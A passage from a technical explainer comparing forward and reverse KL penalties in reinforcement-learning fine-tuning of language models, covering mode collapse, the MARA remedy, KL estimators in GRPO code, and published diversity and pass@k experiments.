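GX-Chen and colleagues' own remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards of good answers. Developers first set a threshold for what counts as good. In each batch, the method finds the good answer z that the reference model considers most likely. Every good answer y then receives the reward

r(z) + β log [π_ref(z) / π_ref(y)]

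and all other answers keep their original rewards. The bonus is larger for less familiar answers, by exactly the amount needed to cancel the reference model's preference under a reverse KL penalty.

In the example with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, a threshold of 0.5 classes A and B as good. A's reward stays at 1 and B's rises from 0.9 to 1.018. Under reverse KL, the optimal policy then produces A and B half the time each, even though their original rewards differed.

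The proof of equal shares covers only reverse KL. With the same adjusted rewards but a forward KL penalty, the optimum gives A about 31% and B about 69%. GX-Chen and colleagues also describe a version that gives every good answer both the reward and the reference probability of z. The two versions are equivalent under reverse KL, but only the second produces equal shares under forward KL. The direction of KL therefore affects how developers should apply the remedy.

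MARA also removes much of reverse KL's protection against a faulty reward. With β at 0.1, reverse KL held the faulty one-in-a-million message D from earlier sections to an optimal share of about 0.001%. MARA treats D as a good answer and gives it a large bonus for being unusual, which raises its optimal share to a third. Training might never sample D, but if it did, the penalty would no longer keep D rare. MARA is therefore safer with a reliable checker than with a learned reward model.

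GX-Chen and colleagues nevertheless tested it with a learned reward model, on creative requests to a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The table gives scores from a second reward model on held-out prompts, along with three measures of diversity. The last column counts meaningfully different answers among ten samples. RLOO is another reinforcement learning algorithm, and MARA was added to a version of it.

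| Training | Held-out reward | Varied wording | Varied meaning | Different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA improved the held-out reward and most measures of diversity, but it didn't restore the original model's variety of meaning. The forward version scored higher than the reverse version in every column, which counts against the view that direction matters little. However, the standard errors are about 0.1 for the reward and 0.25 for the last column, so some of those gaps could be noise. The table also lacks a forward KL run without MARA, which would show how much of the gain came from the penalty alone.

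In drug design, MARA found slightly more high-scoring molecules than an established method when both were limited to 10,000 evaluations, with 6,834 versus 6,569 on one task. MARA's results were similar or slightly lower on broader measures of structural variety.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the collapse to maximising average reward and describes KL as only opposing that pressure. Its remedy divides each outcome's reward by its current probability. If training treats that divisor as a constant within each update, it raises the sum of r(y) log π(y), and the best policy without an anchor gives each outcome a probability proportional to its reward. With rewards of 1 and 0.9, A and B would get about 53% and 47%. This is equivalent to minimising forward KL to a target proportional to the reward, so the remedy does depend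 on a direction of KL, though not in the anchor.

### Collapse beyond the optimum

Another experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues suggests that a narrow optimum is only part of the explanation. They asked a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to choose 1 or 2 uniformly at random, and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the correct format. With ordinary KL penalties of several strengths, all but one run settled on a single answer, usually 1, which the original model gave more often. With MARA, many runs gave both numbers almost equally often and followed the format just as reliably.

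The equal-reward rule predicts that ordinary training keeps the original odds between answers 1 and 2. It can't explain a run that settles on 2, the less likely answer at the start, or a run that ends up favoring 1 far more than it did at the start. Something in training must have pushed these policies away from their optimum.

*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of such losses to sampling noise. An ideal update would preserve the odds among equally rewarded answers, but real updates use limited samples, so they shift those odds at random. If two answers start at 50% each and one update moves them to either 60–40 or 40–60, the average share doesn't change, but entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 nats in both cases. Later updates start from the new odds, so the losses tend to accumulate. Huang and colleagues also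 saw entropy fall on average when they gave every sample a reward of −1, even though this penalises common answers most often.

Their remedy compares only the correct answers, using the reverse KL between the policy's distribution over them and the reference model's, so it doesn't penalise the policy for making correct answers more common overall. In tests on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it preserved the variety of correct answers about as well as an ordinary KL penalty while allowing higher accuracy. In this case, changing which answers the penalty compared helped without changing the direction of the KL.

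Noise doesn't make the two directions equivalent, however. Once an answer has become rare, a forward KL penalty pushes much harder to restore it than a reverse KL penalty does, as the earlier example of a nearly lost message showed.

### When the policy can't fit its target

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* challenges the premise that a real language model is flexible enough to reach the optimum of its training objective. With a checker that returns 1 or 0 and a very small β, the optimum is close to the reference model restricted to accepted answers. To reproduce that distribution, a model has to choose each token according to how likely its possible continuations are to pass. For some simple checkers, no standard model can do this exactly. Memorising one accepted answer is much easier, because the model only has to learn a single next token at each step.

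If the ideal distribution is out of reach, training has to choose among imperfect policies. With a reverse KL penalty, the difference between two policies' scores is

difference in pass rate − β × difference in KL from the reference model

As β falls, a small advantage in pass rate can outweigh a large loss of variety. The paper illustrates this with five possible outputs, three of which pass. One policy passes 93% of the time and keeps the reference model's relative probabilities among the three passing outputs. Another passes 98% of the time but gives 88% of its probability to a single output. The second policy scores higher when β is below about 0.064.

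In the paper's three-symbol example, the policy could see only the previous symbol. The ideal distribution had an entropy of about 2 nats, but the reverse KL policy's entropy fell to 0.04 nats as β became very small. Matching the ideal distribution would have required moving 67% of that policy's probability, compared with only 37% for another policy that the same restricted model could represent.

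This is a strong argument against assuming that flexibility makes direction irrelevant, but it doesn't show that a forward KL penalty would work better. The paper recommends minimising forward KL, or a related divergence, to the restricted distribution. GX-Chen and colleagues' criticism is about adding a forward KL penalty to the reward, which is a different objective. So changing the penalty's direction could achieve little even if replacing the whole objective achieved a lot.

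It is also unclear how severe the mismatch is for large models. The distillation results may exaggerate it because the students were much smaller than their teachers, whereas a policy usually has the same architecture as its reference model.

A better-fitting model may not prevent collapse either. When *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* repeated the three-symbol test with a model that could represent the ideal distribution exactly, training with a very small β still collapsed. The early pressure to pass the checker pushed the policy towards a single answer before it could approach the optimum. Starting from a policy trained with a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse, even though the model and the direction of KL were the same.

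## What the KL term in training code computes

Training code may not follow the KL direction named in the paper, though any comparison of forward and reverse KL assumes that it does. One example is GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and scores them against one another. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, writes the anchor as KL(π‖π_ref), the reverse direction, but on average the term in its loss moves the policy the way a forward KL would.

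### Three estimators

Nobody can sum over every possible text, so training code estimates the KL from samples. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares three formulas for doing this. For a text y sampled from the policy, let r = π_ref(y)/π(y). The estimators are

k1 = −log r

k2 = (log r)²/2

k3 = r − 1 − log r

k1 comes straight from the definition of reverse KL, so its average is exactly right, but single values vary a great deal and are often negative. Schulman tried it on two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and centres 0.1 apart. The true KL was 0.005, and the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times that. For k2, which is never negative, it was only 1.4 times the true value. The average of k2 is slightly wrong, though, by 0.2% in this case and by 25% when the centres are 1 apart.

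k3 adds r − 1 to k1. Over the policy's own samples, r averages Σ π(y) · π_ref(y)/π(y) = 1, so the addition averages zero and k3 keeps the right average. It also removes most of the noise when the distributions are close, and it can't be negative. That makes k3 the best of the three for measuring a KL, but training depends on the gradient.

### The right value and the wrong gradient

The policy affects the average of an estimator k in two ways. It determines the value of k for each text, and it determines how often each text comes up. The full gradient therefore has two parts:

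∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k ∇log π(y)]

If developers put k in the loss, the software differentiates it on texts that the policy has already written, which gives only the first part. If they subtract k from the reward as a fixed number, they get only the second. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, work out the first part for all three estimators:

E[∇k1] = Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = 0

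E[∇k2] = Σ π(y) log [π(y)/π_ref(y)] ∇log π(y) = ∇KL(π‖π_ref)

E[∇k3] = Σ π(y) (1 − r) ∇log π(y) = −Σ π_ref(y) ∇log π(y) = ∇KL(π_ref‖π)

The first line is zero because probabilities sum to 1, so putting k1 in the loss adds noise without anchoring the model to the reference. k2 is a biased estimate of the reverse KL, but its expected gradient is exactly the reverse KL gradient. k3's expected gradient is the forward KL gradient, the same one that a likelihood loss on the reference model's texts would give.

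All of k3's anchoring comes from r − 1, the term added to reduce noise. Schulman points out that multiplying this term by any constant would leave k3's average value unchanged, but Tang and Munos show that it would multiply the anchor's strength by the same constant. Tang and Munos regard the forward KL in GRPO as a bug, whereas Zhang and colleagues treat the direction of the KL as a design choice.

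k1 works as intended when it is part of the reward. The second part of its gradient is E[log(π/π_ref) ∇log π], which is the reverse KL gradient. Ziegler and colleagues used k1 this way in their modified reward for GPT-2, so their method penalised reverse KL.

### A two-message example

Suppose the reference model sends messages A and B with equal probability, but the policy sends A 90% of the time and B 10%. The reverse KL is 0.368 nats and the forward KL is 0.511. The ratio r is 0.556 for A and 5 for B. Each message has one adjustable score, and the last column shows how strongly an anchor with β = 1 pushes up B's score.

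| Term and position | Average value | Average push on B |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the loss | 0.368 | 0 |
| k2 in the loss | 0.285 | 0.198 |
| k3 in the loss | 0.368 | 0.400 |
| k1 in the reward | 0.368 | 0.198 |
| k3 in the reward | 0.368 | −0.202 |

The exact gradients are 0.198 for reverse KL and 0.400 for forward KL. A training log that records k3 would show the reverse KL, 0.368, even though the loss was applying the forward KL gradient. It is therefore hard to tell from a chart of "KL to the reference" which direction the anchor used.

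The last row shows the most serious problem, because training makes B even rarer when the policy should send it more often. This happens because k3 deducts 2.39 from B's reward and only 0.14 from A's. Adding k3 to both the loss and the reward would give 0.400 − 0.202 = 0.198, the correct push for reverse KL.

### Rare messages and old samples

In an earlier example, the probability of a good message B had fallen from 10% under the reference model to one in a million under the policy, and forward KL pushed it back up about 8,000 times as hard as reverse KL did. With k3, nearly all of that push comes from the rare samples in which the policy produces B, where r is 100,000. If training instead used a likelihood loss on the reference model's texts, B would appear regularly. Much of the practical case for forward KL therefore depends on which model generates the texts, and in GRPO it is the policy.

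The rare, huge updates also cause trouble of their own. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) blames them for noisy gradients and unstable training. Its remedy is to multiply k3 by w = π/π_old, where π_old is the version of the policy that wrote the samples. Zhang and colleagues had already noted that GRPO lacked this weight. Both papers describe it as a correction for samples from an older policy, but it matters even when the samples are fresh. In that case w equals 1 but still has a gradient, and differentiating the product gives

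∇(w k3) = w [k3 + 1 − r] ∇log π = w log(π/π_ref) ∇log π

If the code differentiates w as well as k3, the r terms cancel. This removes the huge updates and leaves the reverse KL gradient, so the correction changes the anchor from forward to reverse KL.

When the samples come from an earlier policy and the importance weight is missing, neither direction describes the result exactly. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that k3 then estimates neither KL. The forward result still applies to the original GRPO runs, because *DeepSeekMath* reports only one policy update after each round of sampling.

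Some developers have changed KL estimators for reasons unrelated to direction. *MDPO* (2025), a paper on language models that fill in masked text, found little difference between k2 and k3 in early tests and chose k2 because it was simpler. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) chose k2 because the exponential in k3 was unstable over whole sequences. In a GRPO-style loss, switching from k3 to k2 also replaces forward KL with reverse KL.

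### Token by token

GRPO calculates k3 separately for each token, and the gradients add up to

Σ_t E[∇KL(π_ref(·|y_<t) ‖ π(·|y_<t))]

where the average is over openings y_<t that the policy wrote. The forward KL for whole texts has the same terms but averages over openings from the reference model, and a likelihood loss on human data uses openings that people wrote. Like on-policy distillation, k3 therefore gives no practice in continuing openings that the policy no longer writes, such as the start of a proof by contradiction. On the other hand, k3 does apply after the policy's own odd openings, which human texts may never contain.

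Tang and Munos point out that this sum isn't the gradient of any standard divergence between whole texts. The earlier formula for the optimal policy under forward KL therefore only roughly describes the policy GRPO learns for long answers.

Token-level losses also miss part of the reverse KL's gradient. Suppose the policy and the reference model both start with X or Y half the time each. After Y they agree completely, but after X they differ by 2 nats. The reverse KL for whole texts is 1 nat, and the policy could lower it by choosing X less often. The gradient with respect to X's score is 0.5, so gradient descent lowers that score. A token-level loss has zero gradient at the first word, because the two models agree there. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* restores the missing part by adding the log ratios of all later tokens to each token's penalty. Forward KL for whole texts has no such part,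 because the policy does not affect how often the reference model writes X.

### Accuracy and stability in practice

Tang and Munos first tested the estimators on a table of 100 possible outputs with random rewards. As expected from the derivation, a policy trained with k3 in the loss approached the optimum for a forward KL penalty and stayed away from the optimum for a reverse KL penalty. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 7,500 maths problems. At β = 0.001, k3 in the loss and a correct reverse KL gradient gave similar rewards at the same distance from the reference model. They suggest that the policy stayed so close to the reference that the two KL directions were nearly equal.

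The difference was clear when they distilled a 70-billion-parameter model into the 8-billion-parameter one, which starts much further from its target. The correct token-level gradient steadily lowered the reverse KL, k3 made little progress, and gradients for whole answers worked better than either. Because reverse KL was both the training objective and the measure of success, the test shows that k3 minimises reverse KL poorly, but not which student was more useful.

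In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems, with β between 0.05 and 1. With k1 in the loss, training became unstable at some values of β for Qwen and at most for Llama. With k3 in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every value. Shah and colleagues attribute this to high bias and variance, but the two-message example suggests a more specific cause, a penalty that makes neglected answers even less likely.

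The other two arrangements were stable, and k1 in the reward scored higher than k3 in the loss. These are its average relative gains, reported for β = 0.05 in Qwen's case:

| Model | Maths tests | College science tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

Shah and colleagues conclude that correct gradients should be the default. But their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of KL direction, because k1 in the reward also accounts for each token's effect on later ones and k3 in the loss doesn't. A run with k2 in the loss would have separated this difference from the effect of direction, but the study left k2 out. Using the same β probably favoured reverse KL too, because at equal β a forward KL penalty leaves far more probability on wrong answers.

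They also trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on arithmetic puzzles, using samples from older versions of the policy. Training was unstable without a KL term, and k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss each stabilized it. When they trained the same model to predict the inputs and outputs of code, using samples from the current policy, it did best without a KL term.

The advice to put k1 in the reward can fail with GRPO, which subtracts the average reward of a group of answers and divides by the standard deviation. If every answer in a group is correct, the rewards differ only in their KL penalties, and the division cancels β, so a small β has the same effect as a large one. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* avoids this by adding its KL correction after the division, and it reports that training collapsed when the KL term was added to the reward beforehand. Shah and colleagues mostly used RLOO,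 which subtracts an average without dividing, so those runs avoided the problem.

Zhang and colleagues derived correctly weighted losses for both directions of KL and trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on maths. The table shows accuracy on two AIME contests after 400 steps. DAPO is a variant of GRPO. The last two rows use the version of their method that scored most consistently.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
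|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.5% | 33.5% |
| DAPO | 54.4% | 44.7% |
| Corrected, forward KL | 59.1% | 48.3% |
| Corrected, reverse KL | 57.1% | 50.7% |

Forward and reverse KL each led on one contest by about two points. In a second version of the method, which in theory has the same gradients before clipping, forward KL scored 59.4% on the 2024 contest and reverse KL only 45.4%. The implementation of reverse KL therefore made more difference than the choice of direction did in the first version. The large lead over GRPO doesn't prove that the corrected KL term helps, because Zhang and colleagues also changed how they selected problems and limited the size of updates. Their anchor was also a regularly refreshed copy of the policy, so we can learn little from these scores about staying close to the original model.

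### Checking a published comparison

The names "forward" and "reverse" can mislead. Tang and Munos call KL(π_ref‖π) "reverse", so a reader has to check which distribution comes first in the formula. The formula may also be wrong. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) prints k3 with its ratio inverted, which would give 0.272 in the two-message example instead of 0.368.

The code or its settings should show which estimator the developers used, whether it went into the loss or the reward, and whether they weighted old samples. Common training libraries offer several of these combinations, and Shah and colleagues list the settings that put k1 in the reward for three of the libraries. A fair comparison of forward and reverse KL would also use the same reference model for both, compute both per token or both over whole texts, and try several values of β for each. If a paper reports only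 "GRPO with a KL penalty", the penalty was most likely k3 in the loss, in which case the results belong with the evidence on forward KL, applied token by token to the policy's own text.

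## Which anchor keeps output more diverse

Most direct tests use maths problems or database queries, because a program can check many attempts at each one. The strongest evidence for forward KL comes from DPH-RL, the method in *The Choice of Divergence*. Other comparisons found a much smaller advantage for forward KL or favoured reverse KL, and most of them changed other things besides the KL direction.

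### DPH-RL on database queries

DPH-RL replays stored correct answers for training problems the reference model has mastered and uses only the reward for the rest. In the main experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write SQL database queries using the Bird dataset. They counted a problem as mastered if the model solved it in at least six of eight attempts, which gave 2,248 mastered problems and 6,710 others. Each training step combined 256 stored answers with 2,048 new ones.

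One version of the method applies forward KL to the stored answers, and another applies Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence. The researchers compared both versions with a reverse KL penalty and with two algorithms without an anchor, GRPO and its variant DAPO. They tested the models on new Bird questions, a second SQL benchmark called Spider, and maths, which the training didn't include. In the table, "one attempt" means the model always chose its most likely next token. The maths column averages six benchmarks, with 8 to 64 attempts per problem.

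| Training | Bird, one attempt | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, one attempt | Spider, pass@16 | Maths, several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 75.0% | 71.0% | 93.2% | 60.35% |
| GRPO, no KL | 58.5% | 67.7% | 73.0% | 80.6% | 52.37% |
| DAPO, no KL | 60.0% | 69.0% | 71.1% | 76.7% | 52.63% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 71.0% | 80.6% | 48.45% |
| Forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 77.4% | 85.7% | 60.98% |
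| JS | 62.8% | 72.4% | 76.0% | 84.1% | 60.23% |

Every trained model solved fewer Bird problems in 16 attempts than the original model, although each solved far more in a single attempt. Forward KL had no advantage over reverse KL on Bird, the benchmark closest to the training data, but it led by 5 points on Spider and by more than 12 on maths.

The researchers say reverse KL actively narrows the policy, but the SQL results don't support that. DAPO is the fairest unanchored comparison because the reverse KL run used the same settings. Reverse KL beat it by about 3 points on Bird and 4 on Spider. The penalty did worse than no penalty only in maths. The usual account of mode-seeking doesn't explain this, since the penalty applied only to SQL prompts.

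The Spider results are good evidence of lost variety. The reverse KL model was exactly as accurate as the original on one attempt but 12.6 points worse over 16, so it had lost alternatives rather than basic skill. The maths results are harder to interpret because the researchers didn't report single-attempt maths scores for the SQL-trained models. The drop could mean that a model had fewer approaches to try or that it had forgotten some maths.

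When the researchers trained on maths instead, forward KL did have an advantage on maths. Llama's average score over several attempts was 54.4% with forward KL and 49.6% with reverse KL, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B's was 70.4% and 68.0%. However, about three quarters of the Llama gap came from nine problems on two small contests, AMC 2023 and AIME 2025.

The effect also looked smaller in a 32-billion-parameter SQL model, although that comparison did not include a reverse KL run. GRPO lowered the model's pass@16 on Bird from 79.8% to 78.8%, while forward KL raised it to 80.8%.

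### What else differed between the anchors

The appendices show that the reverse KL baseline applied both the reward and the penalty to all 8,958 problems instead of using the split. The forward KL anchor also contained only correct answers, whereas a reverse KL penalty pulls the policy toward everything the reference model tends to write, including its mistakes.

The baseline may not have followed a reverse KL gradient. The researchers don't name its KL estimator and say only that the implementation is consistent with standard GRPO, whose k3 loss follows a forward KL gradient on average. If the baseline used that loss, the experiment compared two forward KL anchors, one on the policy's own text and one on stored text. The source of the text could then explain much of the result.

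The anchors also differed in strength. Let u be the policy's probability for a stored answer divided by the reference model's. The next table shows how strongly each loss pushes up that answer's log-probability, including the weight the researchers gave the loss. It also includes an α-divergence with α = 0.2, which is close to reverse KL, but the researchers applied it to the same stored answers.

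| Loss | Weight | u = 0.9 | u = 0.5 | u = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| JS | 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.017 |
| α-divergence, α = 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.003 |

Forward KL pushes up the probability of a stored answer equally hard whatever u is. These pushes would balance once the policy matched the reference model if each problem had many stored answers, but with only one, the loss keeps pushing up that answer's probability even after it has recovered. The JS and α-divergence losses, by contrast, stop pushing at u = 1.

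The α = 0.2 run helps separate the effect of the divergence's direction from that of the rest of the method. It averaged 57.9% in maths, closing about three quarters of the gap between the reverse KL baseline and forward KL without switching to forward KL. The split, the correct answers and the stored text probably explain much of that improvement.

On Spider, the same run reached only 80.1% at pass@16, no better than the baseline. Forward KL's further lead there may come from its direction or simply from a stronger penalty. The JS results show that the penalty's strength matters a great deal. With a weight of 0.01, JS scored 68.1% on Bird and 80.8% on Spider, about the same as GRPO with no anchor, and it needed a weight of 0.2 to reach the scores in the first table.

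Another JS run, labelled "Full Data", used every problem in both sets, so the reward and the anchor acted on the same problems. Pass@16 rose to 76.6% on Bird, above the original model's 75.0%, and to 90.3% on Spider. Single-attempt accuracy on Bird fell to 57.4%, compared with 62.8% for the usual JS version and 58.5% for GRPO. The split therefore mainly recovers accuracy on the first attempt, and it somewhat reduces variety rather than preserving it.

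The researchers don't recommend the "Full Data" version. They note that it requires choosing one correct answer even for problems the reference model rarely solves, and that a policy could satisfy both the reward and the anchor by copying that answer. They prefer a stricter split that counts a problem as mastered only if all eight attempts succeed, and they store all eight answers. Although only 692 problems (8% of the total) qualified, the JS model reached 73.5% on Bird and 87.2% on Spider at pass@16, and 61.4% on Bird with a single attempt. Storing several answers to a few problems worked slightly better for variety than storing one answer to each of many problems.

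All of these SQL scores reflect some selection, because the researchers trained each method three times and kept the model with the highest pass@16 on Bird, which was also one of the tests.

### The opposite result in maths

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* includes a comparison in which reverse KL did better than forward KL. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on maths problems and added the KL term to each token's learning signal after GRPO had normalised the rewards. With k3-type estimators, reverse KL had the higher pass@16 on five of six benchmarks, including MATH500, where it scored 84.8% against forward KL's 75.6%. Forward KL scored higher on AIME 2025, with 18.9% against 11.8%.

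They also tried subtracting a baseline, a rough estimate of the expected penalty, so that the k3 term wouldn't always act as a deduction. These are the simple averages over the six benchmarks:

| Training | Average pass@16 |
|---|---|
| None | 36.2% |
| GRPO without KL | 49.5% |
| Forward KL | 47.8% |
| Reverse KL | 52.4% |
| Forward KL with baseline | 46.4% |
| Reverse KL with baseline | 47.9% |

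The baseline cut reverse KL's lead from 4.6 points to 1.5. It also lowered the reverse KL model's MATH500 score by 16.6 points, a larger change than switching KL direction had made. The published standard deviations come from resampling each model's answers, so they don't measure how much the scores would vary between training runs.

The labels are uncertain here too. The paper gives two formulas for the forward k3 estimator and doesn't specify which one the runs used. One averages to forward KL over the policy's samples. The other does so only over the reference model's samples, and over the policy's samples it averages to the chi-squared divergence minus the reverse KL. The problem with the reverse version is that the code, as the appendix describes it, subtracts the value of k3 from the current token's signal. In the earlier two-message example, doing this pushed a neglected message further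 down.

The researchers suggest that forward KL did worse because it kept entropy higher than is useful for maths. If so, their result is consistent with forward KL preserving more variety. The forward KL model may have produced more varied attempts, but too few correct ones.

### When reward training lowers pass@k

Reward training doesn't always reduce pass@k. In the same paper, GRPO without a KL term raised pass@16 on all six benchmarks for all three Qwen3 base models. For the smallest model, pass@16 on AMC 2023 rose from 52.8% to 69.7%, and average accuracy per attempt rose from 13.4% to 40.2%.

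Pass@k depends on both skill and variety, so it can rise while variety falls. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 15% chance of solving it within 16 attempts. Raising the chance per attempt to 10% raises the chance within 16 attempts to 81%, even if the model now uses one method where it used to try five. Pass@k can therefore rise a lot for a base model that often fails on easy problems. The Llama model in the SQL experiment already solved 75% of Bird problems in 16 attempts, so it had less room to improve through skill and could lose more if its variety fell.

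*SAGE* (Lee, Kang and Hwang, 2026) measured a drop when the model had 256 attempts at each problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on maths problems and tested on AIME, AMC 2023 and the hardest part of MATH500. Without a KL term, GRPO lowered average pass@256 from 70.8% to 70.1%, and DAPO lowered it to 69.6%. Both declines are far smaller than the 7-point drop at pass@16 on Bird. How much variety reward training removes seems to depend heavily on the model and the task.

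### A nearly even contest

Lee and colleagues also compared the two directions inside GRPO, with the same weight of 0.05. Their averages over five random seeds were as follows:

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 22.7% | 70.8% |
| GRPO without KL | 25.8% | 70.1% |
| GRPO with reverse KL | 26.6% | 71.4% |
| GRPO with forward KL | 26.5% | 72.7% |
| Their method, SAGE | 28.4% | 72.9% |

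Forward KL solved more problems than reverse KL in 256 attempts and was about as accurate in one. Its lead was about one and a half of the 60 AIME problems and less than one of the 40 AMC problems. On MATH500, reverse KL was slightly ahead. Forward KL's optimal policy does waste probability on wrong answers, as Lee and colleagues argue, but its pass@1 score here shows almost no loss of accuracy.

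Lee and colleagues estimate reverse KL with k3. If they put that term in the loss, as GRPO code usually does, their reverse KL run also followed a forward KL gradient on the policy's own text, which may explain why the two runs were so similar.

This would change the interpretation of SAGE too. The method keeps the reverse KL penalty but multiplies the reference model's probabilities by a "guide" that favours less explored reasoning. In the best version, the guide is

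q = 1 + 0.3 × (H − 1.2)

wherever the entropy H of the policy's next-token distribution exceeds 1.2 nats, and 1 elsewhere. At any one position, q is the same for every possible next token. With k3 in the loss and q held constant, the average gradient is therefore

q ∇KL(π_ref‖π)

This is the forward KL gradient multiplied by q. At an entropy of 2.2 nats, for example, the anchor would be 30% stronger than usual. SAGE may work by applying more forward KL where several continuations are plausible, although the paper presents it as a way to keep reverse KL.

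### Covering rewards instead of the reference model

*Beyond Mode Collapse* is sometimes relevant to this debate because its method, DMPO, approximates a forward KL. But the target is a distribution based on rewards, and the reference model plays no part in it. For each prompt, DMPO samples a group of answers and gives each answer y_i in the group a target share

p_i = exp(r_i/α) / Σ_j exp(r_j/α)

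where α is a temperature that controls how strongly the target favours high rewards. It then calculates the policy's own share for each answer from the average log-probability per token, so that long answers aren't at a disadvantage. Training adds the squared difference between the two sets of shares to the ordinary GRPO loss. The researchers chose squared error because the gradient of a true forward KL can become huge when the policy has nearly abandoned an answer.

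Suppose a group contains seven copies of message A and one of message B, both with a reward of 1. All eight samples have the same target share, so training raises B's probability relative to A's. If the group contains only A, the target matches the policy, so training doesn't bring B back. DMPO can therefore slow the loss of a message the policy still produces, but unlike stored text, it can't restore one that has disappeared from the samples.

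The researchers tested DMPO on optimisation puzzles such as finding a short route through several cities. They measured how often its solutions were valid and how good they were compared with a conventional solver's, counting invalid solutions as zero.

| Benchmark and method | Valid solutions | Quality, all attempts | Quality, valid solutions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text puzzles, GRPO | 83.4% | 40.1% | 48% |
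| Text puzzles, DMPO | 85.3% | 43.9% | 51% |
| Image puzzles, GRPO | 55.7% | 38.4% | 69% |
| Image puzzles, DMPO | 61.9% | 43.1% | 70% |

The paper treats the higher quality scores as evidence that DMPO keeps exploring. The last column, which divides quality by the share of valid solutions, makes that less convincing. On the image puzzles, nearly all of the gain came from producing more valid solutions, and the valid ones were hardly better than before.

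The main results don't count distinct answers either, and DMPO's policy had lower entropy than GRPO's. A version with JS divergence instead of squared error scored 38.6% for quality on the image puzzles, almost the same as GRPO. DMPO seems useful for training, but these results are weak evidence that a mass-covering divergence keeps output varied.

### Does pass@k measure the variety people want?

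Pass@k suits tasks where someone will check many attempts and keep one that works, such as a search for a proof, but it is less suitable for conversation. A model that solves every problem by the same method scores 100%, the same as a model that uses five methods. Random guesses can also raise the score. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses at a problem would include the right answer about 23% of the time.

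The score also depends on sampling temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its likely tokens. Lee and colleagues tested their models at a temperature of 0.3, while the SQL tests of DPH-RL used 1.0. If each message were a single token, a policy that produced A six times as often as B at a temperature of 1.0 would produce it about 390 times as often at 0.3. Two papers can therefore report different amounts of surviving variety partly because they used different temperatures.

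In a separate test, *The Choice of Divergence* counted approaches directly. It built a model that answered SQL questions in five styles, trained the model with each KL direction, and drew 32 answers to each question. After training with reverse KL, most answers were in one style, whereas forward KL preserved the mixture much better. Counting styles is closer to what users of a chatbot would notice, but the test identified styles only by how an answer began, so two answers that opened differently could contain the same query.

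Lee and colleagues searched correct AIME solutions for keywords that signalled particular methods. Proof by contradiction appeared in 0.7% of solutions before reward training, 0.8% after GRPO and 3.3% after SAGE. Pass@256 barely reflected this difference, with SAGE scoring only 1.5 points above GRPO. Keywords are a crude way to identify a proof method, and the analysis didn't include the forward KL model.

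Even a direct count can be misleading when it is taken over many samples. Suppose a policy uses one style 80% of the time and four others 5% of the time each. On average, 32 answers would contain 4.2 of the five styles, which looks varied. But most users who ask a question once will see the dominant style, so they would gain little from an anchor that only keeps rare answers from vanishing.

For conversation and creative writing, the evidence also leans towards forward KL, but it is thin. Forward KL gave more varied output in Wang and colleagues' dialogue test, but with much lower accuracy. It also gave more varied output in GX-Chen and colleagues' test on creative requests, but the difference could be noise. Neither group checked whether people found the extra variety useful. A chatbot that rephrases one story plot five times could score as well on distinct word pairs as one that offers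 five different plots, even though a writer might want the different plots.

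## Which anchor keeps words meaning what they meant

Suppose a speaker sees red and blue cards equally often and names the colour of each one. During reward training with a cooperative listener, the speaker starts saying "blue" for red cards and "red" for blue ones. The listener learns the same swap, so the reward doesn't fall. Half of the messages are still "red" and half "blue". If an anchor compares this overall distribution with a text-only model of English, both the forward and the reverse KL are zero.

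The swap becomes visible only when the comparison takes the card into account. Suppose people name the right colour 95% of the time, and the speaker now does so 5% of the time. For each card, the forward KL from people to the speaker is

0.95 ln(0.95/0.05) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.95) ≈ 2.65 nats

The reverse KL is also 2.65 nats, because the two distributions are mirror images of each other. The divergence here therefore depends only on whether we condition on the card.

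The direction of the KL matters more when the swap is nearly complete. If the speaker names the right colour only one time in a million, the forward KL is 12.9 nats and the reverse KL is 3.0. Reverse KL is lower because the speaker's usual message, the wrong colour, is one that people also use 5% of the time. Even so, both conditional anchors penalise the swap, and neither text-only anchor does.

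### The trouble with text-only anchors

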